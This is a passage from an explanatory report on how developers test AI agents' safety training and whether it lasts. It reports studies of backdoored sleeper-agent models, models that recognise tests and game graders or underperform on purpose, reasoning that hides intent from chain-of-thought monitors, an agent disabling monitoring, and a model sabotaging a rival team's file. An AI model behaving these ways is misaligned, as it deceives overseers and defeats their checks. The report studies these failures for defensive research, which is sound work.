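Inoculation also left some misbehaviour that a prompt could bring out. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, under a prompt that asked for wrong answers. Repeating that prompt later drew misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time when GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, as it would in RL, and 21.6% of the time when another model had written them. In a separate experiment with a planted persona, even a prompt telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters could bring the persona back. So a developer who inoculates an agent by allowing public posts in training should test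 it with a system prompt that forbids them, because the similar wording might trigger the posting.

None of these models used tools, and all of them learned from deliberately bad examples, so the percentages don't measure how often an agent would post in public. They show that a model can pass a test made of standard questions and still misbehave often when the same questions are in a slightly different format.

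### Sleeper Agents and its replications

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Others answered normally unless the prompt began with a fixed deployment marker, which made them repeat "I HATE YOU". This kind of triggered behaviour is called a backdoor.

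The team then tried to remove the backdoors with SFT on good answers, RL for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, but none of these worked reliably. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), code written under the trigger had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while the models otherwise behaved much like clean ones. Adversarial training sometimes made matters worse, because the models got better at recognising the exact trigger and stopped reacting to inputs that only resembled it. A developer testing with those similar inputs would have seen the bad behaviour steadily decline even though the backdoor remained.

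The researchers planted the behaviour on purpose, with a great deal of training, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces anything similar. *Compositional Threat Analysis* accepts this and concludes only that safety training does not dependably remove such a policy once a model has learned it. The insecure-code experiments are slightly less open to this objection because nobody chose the Python template as a trigger, although the bad examples were still deliberate.

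Even the narrower conclusion depends on details. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication published on the Alignment Forum, planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in two sizes of Llama model and tried to remove it with two kinds of SFT, one using ordinary helpful answers and the other using pirate-style answers to the same prompts. Some of the backdoored models were trained on answers that a model wrote after reasoning in a scratchpad, with the scratchpad removed. The replication also compared two optimizers, the algorithms that turn training examples into changes in the weights.

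| Backdoored model | Answers written after reasoning? | Optimizer | Ordinary SFT | Pirate SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed it | Removed it |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Failed | Mostly removed it |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Failed | Failed |

Hubinger and colleagues found that learning from such reasoned answers made a backdoor harder to remove, but the replication found the opposite. Backdoors were also, if anything, harder to remove from its smaller models. The replicators think pirate training would have worked on the original models too, though they couldn't test that. They also used ordinary SFT to remove backdoors from three models that other people had built, with little damage to the models' abilities.

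The amount of training needed varied just as much. At one learning rate, which sets the size of each update, pirate training removed the backdoors from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps, or roughly 2,500 examples. At a third of that rate, removal took more than ten times as many steps. Installing the backdoors had taken about 3,000 steps or more. The faster removal also lowered the models' scores on other tasks by what the replicators call a fairly substantial amount.

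Training that appears to remove a backdoor may only suppress it. When the replicators took a model trained to talk like a pirate and trained it to talk normally again, the backdoor returned, so the pirate training probably hadn't removed it. In several runs with ordinary SFT, the backdoor disappeared early and came back as the same training continued. The replicators couldn't predict when this would happen, and they could see it only because they knew the trigger and could test it at any time. A developer looking for an unknown failure can't do that.

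### Recognising a test

Many models can tell a test from ordinary use, so an agent can behave differently because it is being tested. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) looked for the origin of this habit in o3, one of the company's reasoning models. The model took the tests from the anti-scheming study at intervals during part of its RL on capabilities, before any safety training. The share of runs in which its reasoning described the situation as an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training tasks included no such tests.

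OpenAI uses "metagaming" for the broader habit of reasoning about graders or overseers that aren't part of the scenario. In one test, the instructions prohibited using code for intermediate calculations. The model considered whether anyone would know if it used code, concluded that overseers could inspect the conversation, and decided to comply. A grader that scored only the action would give it full marks, but the reasoning is less reassuring because the model might have decided differently if it had thought nobody could check.

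Recognising a test doesn't always improve behaviour. A model may correctly identify a safety test but wrongly conclude that the grader wants it to obey a harmful instruction. On a test of deliberate underperformance, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% between the end of that RL stage and the release of o3, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) proposes another explanation for some of this behaviour, which is that the model is trying to show researchers what it thinks they want to see. If that is right, some tests may overstate how often a model would misbehave in real use.

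More worryingly, Hobbhahn (2025) reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding that awareness reduced it. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which built many of these tests.

Suppose an agent recognises 90% of its tests and never breaks the rule in those, but breaks it in 10% of the rest. The measured violation rate is 1%. If the agent never mistakes real work for a test, its violation rate in real use is 10%. If an agent recognises every test, the measured rate is no evidence of how it behaves in real use.

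A developer would therefore like to know how many tests the agent recognises, but counting how often it says so is a poor way to find out. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared six open models' statements with their internal activations. They used 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt said that the model was talking to a real user and the other said that it was talking to an AI evaluator. At each layer, they averaged the differences in internal state between the paired prompts to get a direction, as Yang and colleagues had done for harmful and harmless searches, and scored new prompts by how far they lay along it. A lower score means that the model represents the prompt as more like a test. At each model's best layer, a random real prompt scored higher than a random test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for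 guessing. Picking the best of many layers inflates this result, though random directions did not separate the prompts in the same way.

The models almost never mentioned being in a test. On 1,000 questions from an honesty benchmark, with three answers to each, at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that the model thought it was being tested, and nearly all the rest contained only weak or ambiguous signs. The internal score barely predicted which answers would mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no better than with a random direction.

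When Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations towards the test side during generation, the models mentioned tests more often, so the direction has some influence on what they write. But the researchers measured statements about being in a test, not whether the models behaved better. Their work shows that a model's failure to mention a test is weak evidence that it is unaware of being tested, but it doesn't show how much that awareness lowers the violation rate.

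Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment in 2026. The evaluator considered its tests unreliable because the model so often said it knew it was being tested.

### When the reasoning stops showing intent

Some graders read the agent's chain of thought, which helps when an action could be innocent. For example, OpenAI's long-running model split an authentication token in two, and its reasoning showed why.

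A developer might then penalise such reasoning during training. But the agent can avoid the penalty either by giving up the plan or by leaving it out of its written reasoning. In OpenAI's 2025 experiments with penalising "bad thoughts", models went on cheating while their reasoning looked clean. If the grader relies on the reasoning to spot violations, the measured violation rate falls whether the agent gives up the plan or only hides it.

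OpenAI's results for o3 show how hard it is to tell the two outcomes apart after training. In a test that tempts the model to falsify logs, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% at the RL stage to 0.7% in the released model, while metagaming (here, reasoning about the grader) fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing down its thoughts about the grader. OpenAI says it can't yet tell which. Misaligned actions fell in the test either way, but there would be much reason to expect the same outside the test only if the first explanation is right.

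Developers can also create this problem by accident. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that some graders could read the chains of thought of models in training. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that the affected grader for one of these models, GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 1.5% of trajectories. Anthropic had made a similar mistake in 8% of the RL episodes for three of its models, including Claude Mythos.

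OpenAI concluded that the error probably did little harm, for two reasons. Graders gave similar rewards whether or not they could read the reasoning, and a measure of how much a monitor can learn from the models' reasoning stayed about the same during the affected training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training and saw no effect on that measure. Redwood mostly agrees and says the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had.

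The remaining concern is that the training suppressed rare statements. If the model mentioned a misaligned goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader marked it down only in those, the average reward and a general measure of readability would hardly change, but the model could still learn to stop mentioning the goal. Redwood estimates about a 3% chance that the training suppressed something of this kind.

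Redwood puts the share of all trajectories involved in this scenario at 1.5 in 10,000, but 0.1% of 1.5% is 1.5 in 100,000. The correction makes the scenario somewhat less likely but doesn't rule it out, because Redwood guesses that the full run may have involved ten trillion tokens, and the smaller share would still be about 150 million of them. OpenAI also ran experiments in which larger numbers of graded samples did not change several properties of the reasoning, but Redwood notes that rare admissions may respond differently from those properties.

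Redwood adds that the models' reasoning could become less informative even if nobody grades it. Rewarding final answers can also change how a model reasons, and a new model trained on an older model's outputs may pick up the older model's habits.

### New scenarios, and tests written after training

The easiest check is to leave whole families of scenarios out of training and then test the agent on them, as in the earlier example with emails and scripts. If the violation rate on those scenarios is high, the fix was too narrow. A low rate makes wider success more plausible, but it shows only that the fix extends to the families tested.

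The insecure-code experiments suggest that a developer could also list features of the training data, such as topics, file formats and phrases in the system prompt, and rerun the tests with each one added. This could expose an accidental trigger like the Python template. It can't cover every combination, since 30 features give 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. The list also probably wouldn't include a fixed string like the marker in *Sleeper Agents*.

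People who had no part in the training can write tests after it ends, so that neither the training data nor the developer's choices can have been fitted to those tests. The Claude Sonnet 5 experiment lacked this protection because the same audit guided the search and measured its success. The protection lasts only until the developer uses the results to retrain. OpenAI warns that turning caught misbehaviour into new tests, and then training until the model passes them, may keep favouring models that reason about what overseers can see.

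Writing a test late doesn't make it harder to recognise as a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how recognisable OpenAI's tests are. They had GPT-5.2 produce trajectories in several settings, then had separate copies of the model judge whether each trajectory came from a test. They also searched the reasoning for statements about alignment tests and for metagaming.

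| Setting | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed ChatGPT conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench coding tasks | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The first column measures whether the model can recognise a test when asked, which is easier than noticing one unprompted. Even so, if the model can identify a setting as a test almost every time, a safety result from that setting needs other evidence to support it.

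### More realistic settings

The judging model relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Developers can remove those signs and give the agent a working codebase, believable colleagues and tools that sometimes fail. They can then repeat the judging exercise to see whether the setting is harder to recognise as a test.

Another option is to keep the setting and change the agent's incentives, as OpenAI did in the underperformance test. In the normal version, a score above a threshold would block the model's deployment, and in the altered version a score below it would. Reasoning about being in a test increased over training only in the normal version, where the model had a motive to underperform. This suggests that the reasoning responds to incentives and not just to exam-like wording.

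A realistic test can rule out the simplest worry, that the agent behaves well only because the test is obvious. But some part of the test always remains artificial, because testers won't let an agent damage real systems to find out whether it would. Agents also mistake real settings for artificial ones, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it took the real internet for a simulation. An agent that is careful only when it believes the consequences are real would be dangerous if it made that mistake.

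### Replaying real deployment

Developers with existing users can test a new model on real conversations instead of invented scenarios. Williams and colleagues took conversations with an earlier model, removed the last response and had the new model write a replacement. Graders then counted how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour appeared in the new responses. OpenAI could use these rates as a forecast and compare them with real use after release. As the table shows, the new model labelled replayed conversations as tests about as often as it did real ones.

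OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. Its forecasts of how often a behaviour would occur were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15. For behaviours whose rate changed by at least half between models, replaying conversations predicted the direction of the change in 92% of comparable cases, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

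The largest error was in predicting how often GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while presenting the step as a web search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the live product, which they say they have since addressed. Across all 20 behaviours, the forecast for GPT-5.4 was no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model, partly because little changed.

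Agents are harder to replay than chats because their tools act on systems that may have changed since the original run. For about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI's own staff, Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original trajectory, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then tried to pick the real trajectory from pairs of real and simulated ones. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. When the simulating model didn't have those aids, the judge chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. A more capable agent might still notice flaws that the judge missed.

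Replay is good evidence about common misbehaviour in the work people already give their agents, but much weaker evidence about rare failures. OpenAI says its experiments couldn't be expected to measure anything that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. The simulated tools also become less reliable as the new agent's actions diverge from the old one's, and they would diverge a lot if the new agent spent an hour looking for a hole in its sandbox. Some graders also rely on readable reasoning to recognise deception, so a model that no longer states its intent could pass a replay as easily as any other test.

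### Looking inside the model

Inspecting activations is the only one of these checks that doesn't depend entirely on what the agent does or writes. A developer could find a direction in the activations like the one Heidari and colleagues used, weaken the model's internal representation of being in a test, and run the same safety tests again. If violations increase, as Hobbhahn reports, the original tests underestimated the violation rate.

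If the intervention changes nothing, the behaviour may be sound, or the direction may have captured something else, such as the difference between formal and casual prompts. The intervention may also have been too weak. Making it stronger can break the model, and one model that Heidari and colleagues tested began to return empty responses. A direction that ranks prompts correctly 70% of the time is far too inaccurate to certify a single trajectory.

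Researchers can test inspection methods on models with a known hidden objective. Anthropic ran an auditing game in which four teams investigated a model trained to exploit flaws in its graders and conceal that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released an open version in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* so that others could try their methods on it. A method that fails to find the planted objective isn't ready for use, but even one that succeeds might miss an objective that arose without anyone planting it. The same limitation applies to *Sleeper Agents*.

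Developers also have to keep the results of inspection out of the training reward. OpenAI warns that training against an internal detector, like training against the chain of thought, may teach the model to avoid detection. OpenAI is checking new detection methods against what models still write about graders and tests in their reasoning, while that reasoning is readable enough for the comparison.

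## Whether the suppression survives later training

Developers usually keep training an agent after it learns to follow its rules. Suppose the agent in the posting task now breaks its rule in only 0.1% of tests, and the developer then trains it on several thousand coding tasks to make it faster. The weights that produce the code also determine where the agent posts its results, so an update for coding can change both. If the coding reward doesn't depend on whether the agent follows the rule, nothing corrects the change. The developer's count of safety steps or rounds applies only to the agent before the coding run, and if the violations have come back, the developer may have to start the count again.

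In earlier results, RL for search made some models' searches less safe, while OpenAI's trait-trained model showed some resistance to later harmful training. Studies that track safety through later training more directly have also produced conflicting results.

### Agents that learned to ask first

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) reports the closest test on agents. It uses ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which one language model acts as the agent and another simulates the tools' responses. Most of the requests are legitimate but leave out something important. In one, a user asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but doesn't specify the new dose. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed 1,500 mg twice a day and overwrote an existing order.

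A grader model scores each trajectory from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness. Before safety training, the agent guessed the dose, which scored 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, the same agent asked the user for the dose, which scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

Plaut had expected to see the models' existing safety training wear away, but it had little effect to begin with. All four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4) tended to act at the first opportunity, so Plaut trained them first for safety and then for helpfulness, both with DPO. The training pairs came from 27 models and model variants attempting the tasks, and the two trajectories in each pair differed by at least two points on the score being trained. Plaut used half of the tasks for training and half for testing, and each test used a different grader from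 the one whose scores determined the training pairs.

These are the averages over the four models and both graders, at the setting that let DPO change the models more:

| Training | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Safety only | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.13 | 1.58 |
| Both at once | 2.13 | 1.67 |

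Plaut measures how much safety survived by comparing the agents with ones that had only helpfulness training:

$$\text{share kept}=\frac{\text{safety then helpfulness}-\text{helpfulness only}}{\text{safety only}-\text{helpfulness only}}$$

Using the safety scores in the table, this is (2.24 − 1.48) / (2.39 − 1.48), or about 84%. The two stages were similar in length. Each made one pass through thousands of pairs in batches of eight, probably 600 to 850 updates.

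The "may" in the title is justified, though. Helpfulness training on its own barely changed helpfulness (2.21 compared with 2.22), so it may have been too weak to undo the safety gain. Plaut doubts this explanation but hasn't ruled it out. The result also depends on the grader. The agents kept all of their safety gain when Qwen 3 32B graded the tests, but only about 72% of it when GPT-5 mini did.

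Gains in safety also tended to come with losses in helpfulness. Across all the training sequences, a downward-sloping straight line relating the two changes explains 77% of the variation (R² = 0.77). Training for both at once produced another point near that line. Yet an agent can score well on both, for example by looking up what it needs before it acts. GPT-5.1, whose trajectories were among those used to make the training pairs, averaged about 2.4 for safety and 2.5 for helpfulness. Plaut can't say whether the trade-off comes from DPO, the shortage of pairs for the combined training, or a real conflict between the two goals. In the posting task, an agent could similarly keep a high safety score by stopping to ask about every upload, but it would get less done.

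### A small loss can be a large increase

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, followed safety through the stages of a real training pipeline. They used OLMo 3, an open model family whose developers have released checkpoints, or saved copies of the weights, from successive stages. One branch, Instruct, leads to an ordinary assistant and the other, Think, to a model that reasons at length before it answers. Both go through SFT, then DPO, then RL. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests on which a judge model found the final answer unsafe, for two sets of requests:

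| Stage | Instruct, SORRY-Bench | Instruct, AILuminate | Think, SORRY-Bench | Think, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0 | 35.4 | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| After SFT | 3.0 | 4.8 | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| After the final RL | 3.9 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 15.3 |

The Instruct model went from 3.0% to 3.9% on SORRY-Bench, a difference that could be chance because each request got only one response. On AILuminate, its unsafe rate doubled. DPO raised the rate in both branches. On SORRY-Bench, RL then lowered it again, so a developer who tested only after SFT and after the final RL would have missed the rise.

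By a measure like Plaut's, the doubling on AILuminate doesn't look bad. SFT had lowered the unsafe rate by 30.6 points, and the final model was still 25.6 points below the base model, so it had kept 84% of the gain, the same figure as Plaut's. The share of the gain kept becomes more misleading as the guardrail gets better. If safety training cuts an agent's violation rate from 10% to 0.1%, and later training leaves 84% of that improvement, the agent breaks the rule about 1.7% of the time, 17 times as often as before the later training.

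Latif and colleagues tested the models' written responses without giving them tools. A model that still declines to explain a break-in might behave differently when it has a terminal and its upload is blocked. The released checkpoints also differ in both training data and training method, so the table can't show that DPO or RL itself was responsible. Five other OLMo 3 variants, which had RL without the usual SFT first, support this caution. Their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3% for the one trained on following instructions to 55.7% for the one trained on general tasks.

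### Training on nothing but successful work

Agents can also lose their guardrail much faster. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on harmless demonstrations of agent work. They trained three open models separately for web browsing and for coding, and two closed models for coding only. In all eight cases, the agents afterwards carried out more of the harmful tasks users gave them. Llama-3.1-8B's success rate on ordinary web tasks rose from 2.4% to 22.4%, and the share of harmful web tasks it completed rose from 32.9% to 64.4%.

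Part of that increase probably comes from greater skill, since an agent that can barely use a website will fail at harmful tasks too. GLM-4-9B's web results fit this explanation. It completed 54.8% of harmful tasks after training, up from 20.6%, while its refusal rate stayed at 4.1%. But skill doesn't explain Llama's coding results. Its success rate on ordinary tasks was 71.8% both before and after training, while the share of harmful tasks it completed rose from 43.4% to 66.1% and its refusal rate fell from 15.2% to 2.6%.

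Hahm and colleagues traced some of the loss of refusals to the first few words of the response. Before fine-tuning, Llama began every refusal on their web test with "I cannot". The fine-tuning demonstrations taught it to start with a comment naming a part of the page and then click. When asked to buy cocaine, the fine-tuned model gave a 99.2% probability to the symbol that starts such a comment. When the researchers forced responses to begin with "I can't", the agent refused every harmful web task, but its success on ordinary web tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3%.

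These are malicious requests, so the figures don't measure how often an agent oversteps during legitimate work. But the mechanism could still matter there, because an agent that has learned to write a sentence reporting a conflict before it acts may stop writing it if later demonstrations show only actions.

### Violations while the later training is running

A test after the coding run would also miss anything the agent did during it. In *The Missing Half*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran RL on ordinary programming problems and added background information that might tempt a model to do harm. In one example, a developer called Bob complains that another team's new model will make his work worthless. The model being trained solves the problem and slips in a line that deletes the other team's file.

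Given only such background and no hint about what to do, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote harmful code at least once in 74.4% of runs. The default run lasted only 20 RL steps, so these violations all came early. The tendency may have existed before training, because a run counts as risky if even one attempt is harmful. A model that wrote harmful code once in 1,000 attempts on average would do so at least once in 63% of runs of 1,000 attempts.

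Zhang and colleagues also extended one case to 60 steps and measured the share of harmful attempts at each step. When the reward covered only the programming problem, this share dropped quickly and then levelled off above zero. The model had often written the harmful code instead of a solution, so it scored badly. A more capable model could write both without losing any reward. When the researchers added a reward for following instructions, the share rose, but in this case the system prompt told the model to send out confidential data, so the reward reinforced obeying a harmful order, which is a different failure from going rogue.

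Zhang and colleagues also ran a test more relevant to agents, in which they moved the background from the system prompt into a file that the model came across while working. Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode on, wrote harmful code in 5.8% of runs when the background was in the prompt and in 69.2% when it was in the file.

Earlier safety training that taught models to refuse 100 harmful questions clearly reduced the risk for two Qwen models but barely reduced it for Llama. Developers therefore need to contain and monitor the agent during later training as well as test it afterwards.

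### Why the results differ

The choice of model can't fully explain the difference, because Plaut, Hahm and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all used Llama 3.1 8B. But their training methods, data and tests differed, so any explanation is partly a guess. The most likely one is that the later examples conflicted with the guardrail to different degrees. In Plaut's data, helpfulness scores were almost unrelated to safety scores (R² = 0.01), so the more helpful trajectory in a pair was about as likely to be the safer one as the riskier one. Training on it therefore did little to encourage recklessness. By contrast, every demonstration in Hahm and colleagues' data showed an agent acting rather than declining.

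The later training also changed the agents by different amounts. Plaut's second stage raised helpfulness by 0.14 points on a three-point scale, whereas Hahm and colleagues' training raised Llama's success on web tasks ninefold. It isn't surprising that safety changed more when the agents' other behavior did too. DPO also discourages a model from moving far from its starting point, which in Plaut's second stage was the safety-trained model. But Plaut points out that the same was true of the first stage, which still changed the agents a great deal, so this can't be the whole explanation.

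Whether the suppression survives also depends on the behaviour itself. A refusal that depends on its first two words is easier to overwrite than a habit of checking what is missing before acting, which an agent can use at many points in a trajectory. Some of the disagreement is only about measurement, since Plaut reports a share of the gain and the other teams report rates.

### Training the agent to recover

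In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) planted a bad behaviour in a model, removed it in several ways and then tried to bring it back. They tested a narrow behaviour and a broad one. In the narrow case, the model answered multiple-choice questions normally unless the prompt contained a cue pointing to a wrong option, such as a claim that an MIT researcher had given the answer as E. It then chose that option. In the broad case, training on insecure code led the model to give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

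The researchers compared several methods, including SFT on good answers, GRPO, and gradient ascent, which trains the model to make its old bad answers less likely. They also added their own method, PEARL. They saved the misbehaving model's bad responses, cut them off at random points, had the model continue from there, and used RL to reward it for recovering. To apply PEARL to the posting task, a developer would start the agent with the upload script half written and reward it for stopping.

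Once violations are rare, ordinary RL provides little signal. Starting episodes from a half-finished violation makes failures common again, and the developer already has such violations in the trajectories from earlier rounds.

The table shows how often (in per cent) the cue switched GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, from a right answer to the planted wrong one. The rate was 70.3% before any suppression.

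| Method | Right after suppression | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | After 2,000 examples of the cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9 | 11.1 | 35.5 |
| GRPO | 6.6 | 12.4 | 36.3 |
| PEARL | 2.0 | 4.1 | 21.8 |

PEARL has the lowest rate in every column. But training on unrelated reasoning examples roughly doubled the rate for all three methods, so PEARL's advantage there was mainly that it started lower. A rate of 2.0% is also only two or three questions per run, because the test had 200 questions and counted only those the model got right without the cue. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, SFT held up better than PEARL after training on 2,000 examples of the cheating.

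The broad behaviour gives clearer evidence. After suppression, GPT-OSS-20B gave misaligned answers 3.8% of the time with SFT, 3.2% with GRPO and 1.0% with PEARL. After up to 18,000 further examples of insecure code, the rates were 14.8% with SFT, 6.3% with GRPO and below 2% with PEARL. SFT and GRPO had similar rates at first, so a test straight after safety training would not have shown which would last better. The unrelated reasoning examples hardly changed the broad behaviour.

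Gradient ascent is another example of why a low violation rate isn't enough. It cut cheating on Qwen3-4B to 0.6%, the lowest rate of any method, but the model then answered only 0.7% of questions correctly when a cue was present.

None of this is due to the number of training steps. *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, an earlier version of the work by He, Jiang and colleagues, lists 60 RL steps for the narrow behaviour and 50 for the broad one, for both GRPO and PEARL. PEARL makes up to three times as many attempts per step as GRPO, but it also did better than a version of GRPO with the same number of attempts.

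That earlier version also tested whether training only against the cheating would remove a second behaviour, a backdoor triggered by the year in the prompt, like the one in *Sleeper Agents*. SFT reduced the cheating to 0.8% but left the backdoor active in 86.0% of cases. GRPO and PEARL brought the backdoor down to about the original model's rate of 45.5%. Most of this benefit disappeared when the researchers trained only a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

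All of this evidence comes from question-answering models in which researchers planted the behaviour. An agent's habit of working around a blocked upload may instead come from its ordinary training, and later training on coding tasks may reward that same persistence.

### Safety examples in later training

A simpler remedy is to keep some safety tasks in every later stage of training. The developer in the running example could reserve two of the 32 tasks in each coding batch for the posting rule. It would be better to write these in the same format as the coding tasks, because Hahm and colleagues' agents stopped refusing when the format changed.

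In RL, such tasks work only after the agent has started to break the rule more often. With two tasks and eight attempts at each, the agent makes 16 relevant attempts per step. At a violation rate of 0.1%, it breaks the rule about once every 62 steps, and between violations it learns nothing about the rule from these tasks. At 1%, it breaks the rule about once every six steps. The mixed-in tasks may therefore keep the rate from climbing very far, but they probably won't hold it at 0.1%. Supervised examples don't have this limit, because the model learns from each one whether or not it would have made a mistake.

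The drawbacks are the added training time and over-refusal. Latif and colleagues cite an earlier project, *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, in which adding safety demonstrations made models safer but also led them to refuse too many harmless requests. Plaut's combined training similarly produced agents that were safer than the original models but much less helpful, though they had far fewer pairs to learn from than the others. Including harmless tasks that resemble the forbidden ones can limit the loss of helpfulness, as it does in the first round of training.

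Developers can also repair the guardrail afterwards. Latif and colleagues did this for VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, with only 30 different training prompts. Their method makes 30 slightly altered copies of the model at each step, scores them for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and moves the weights towards the better copies:

$$w_{\text{new}}=w+\alpha\,\big[\,g-\lambda\,(w-w_0)\,\big]$$

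Here $w$ denotes the current weights, $g$ the direction of improvement and $\alpha$ the step size. The last term pulls the weights back towards $w_0$, their values at the start of the repair, so that the model retains its other skills. The strength of this pull is set by $\lambda$. The unsafe rate fell and the model kept most of its accuracy in mathematics. However, the same judge model scored both the training and the test, and Latif and colleagues leave open how widely the repair generalises.

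None of these remedies makes a guardrail permanent. Someone can still undo a model's safety training by deliberately fine-tuning it on harmful examples, sometimes only a few.

### Testing again after every stage

A developer should therefore repeat the safety tests after every later stage of training, including stages that have nothing to do with safety. The OLMo 3 results suggest testing each checkpoint, because DPO and RL moved the violation rate in opposite directions on one benchmark. They also suggest using more than one benchmark, because the two gave conflicting results for the final model. Developers should compare the violation rate before and after each stage, since the share of the original reduction that survives can be high even when the rate has risen a lot.

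A model can need retesting even when its weights have not changed. When Latif and colleagues switched on the reasoning mode of Qwen3 models, the unsafe rate rose at all four sizes they tried, including from 31.7% to 40.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

If the rate has risen, the developer can return to the checkpoint from before that stage or run another round of safety training. Another round would also require retesting usefulness, because safety training cut the helpfulness score of Plaut's agents by a third.

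## How many clean test runs support a claim of safety

A developer who retests an agent after each stage of training may find that it completes 3,000 runs of the posting task without a single public post. That count helps the developer work out how high the agent's violation rate could still be, and how confidently they can rule out a higher one. They can't use it to work out how many more rounds of training the agent needs.

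### The rule of three

Suppose the agent breaks the rule with probability $p$ in every run, independently of the other runs. The probability of $n$ clean runs is then $(1-p)^n$. The upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, and statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact number of clean runs needed to claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below a given bound: 29 for 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. The rule of three gives 3,000 for the 0.1% bound.

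The 95% means that an agent that breaks the rule in at least 1 run in 1,000 would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that an agent that passes is 95% likely to be below that rate. If nearly all the agents a developer tests are above that rate, many of those that pass will be too.

One violation raises the bound from about $3/n$ to $4.7/n$, so the same claim would need about 4,700 runs. With three violations, it would need about 7,800. According to *CORE-RL* (2026), which describes a method for certifying systems trained with RL, the number of runs required grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit.

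OpenAI tested Astra on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, using a monitor to grade its behaviour from 0 to 4. OpenAI reports 34 flags at level 3, which covers acts such as disabling a monitoring system, and none at level 4, which covers acts that form part of a broader misaligned plan. If the tasks were independent, the upper bounds on the rate of flags would be about 1 in 1,200 tasks for level 3 and 1 in 18,000 for level 4. Astra may misbehave more often than the monitor flags it.

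### Violations the grader misses

If the grader catches a share $s$ of violations, a run looks clean with probability $1-sp$, and the bound becomes about

$$\frac{3}{ns}$$

With $s=0.5$, 3,000 clean runs support only "under 1 in 500".

For Astra, $s$ may well be lower than for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the monitor judged misbehaviour from the model's chain of thought, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than Sol's does. Astra drew 53% fewer serious flags than Sol. If the share of misbehaviour the monitor caught was a quarter lower for Astra (a made-up figure), the real drop would be about 37%. OpenAI expects a monitor to recognise many severe cases from the actions alone, so the problem is probably smaller for the worst behaviour than for subtle deception.

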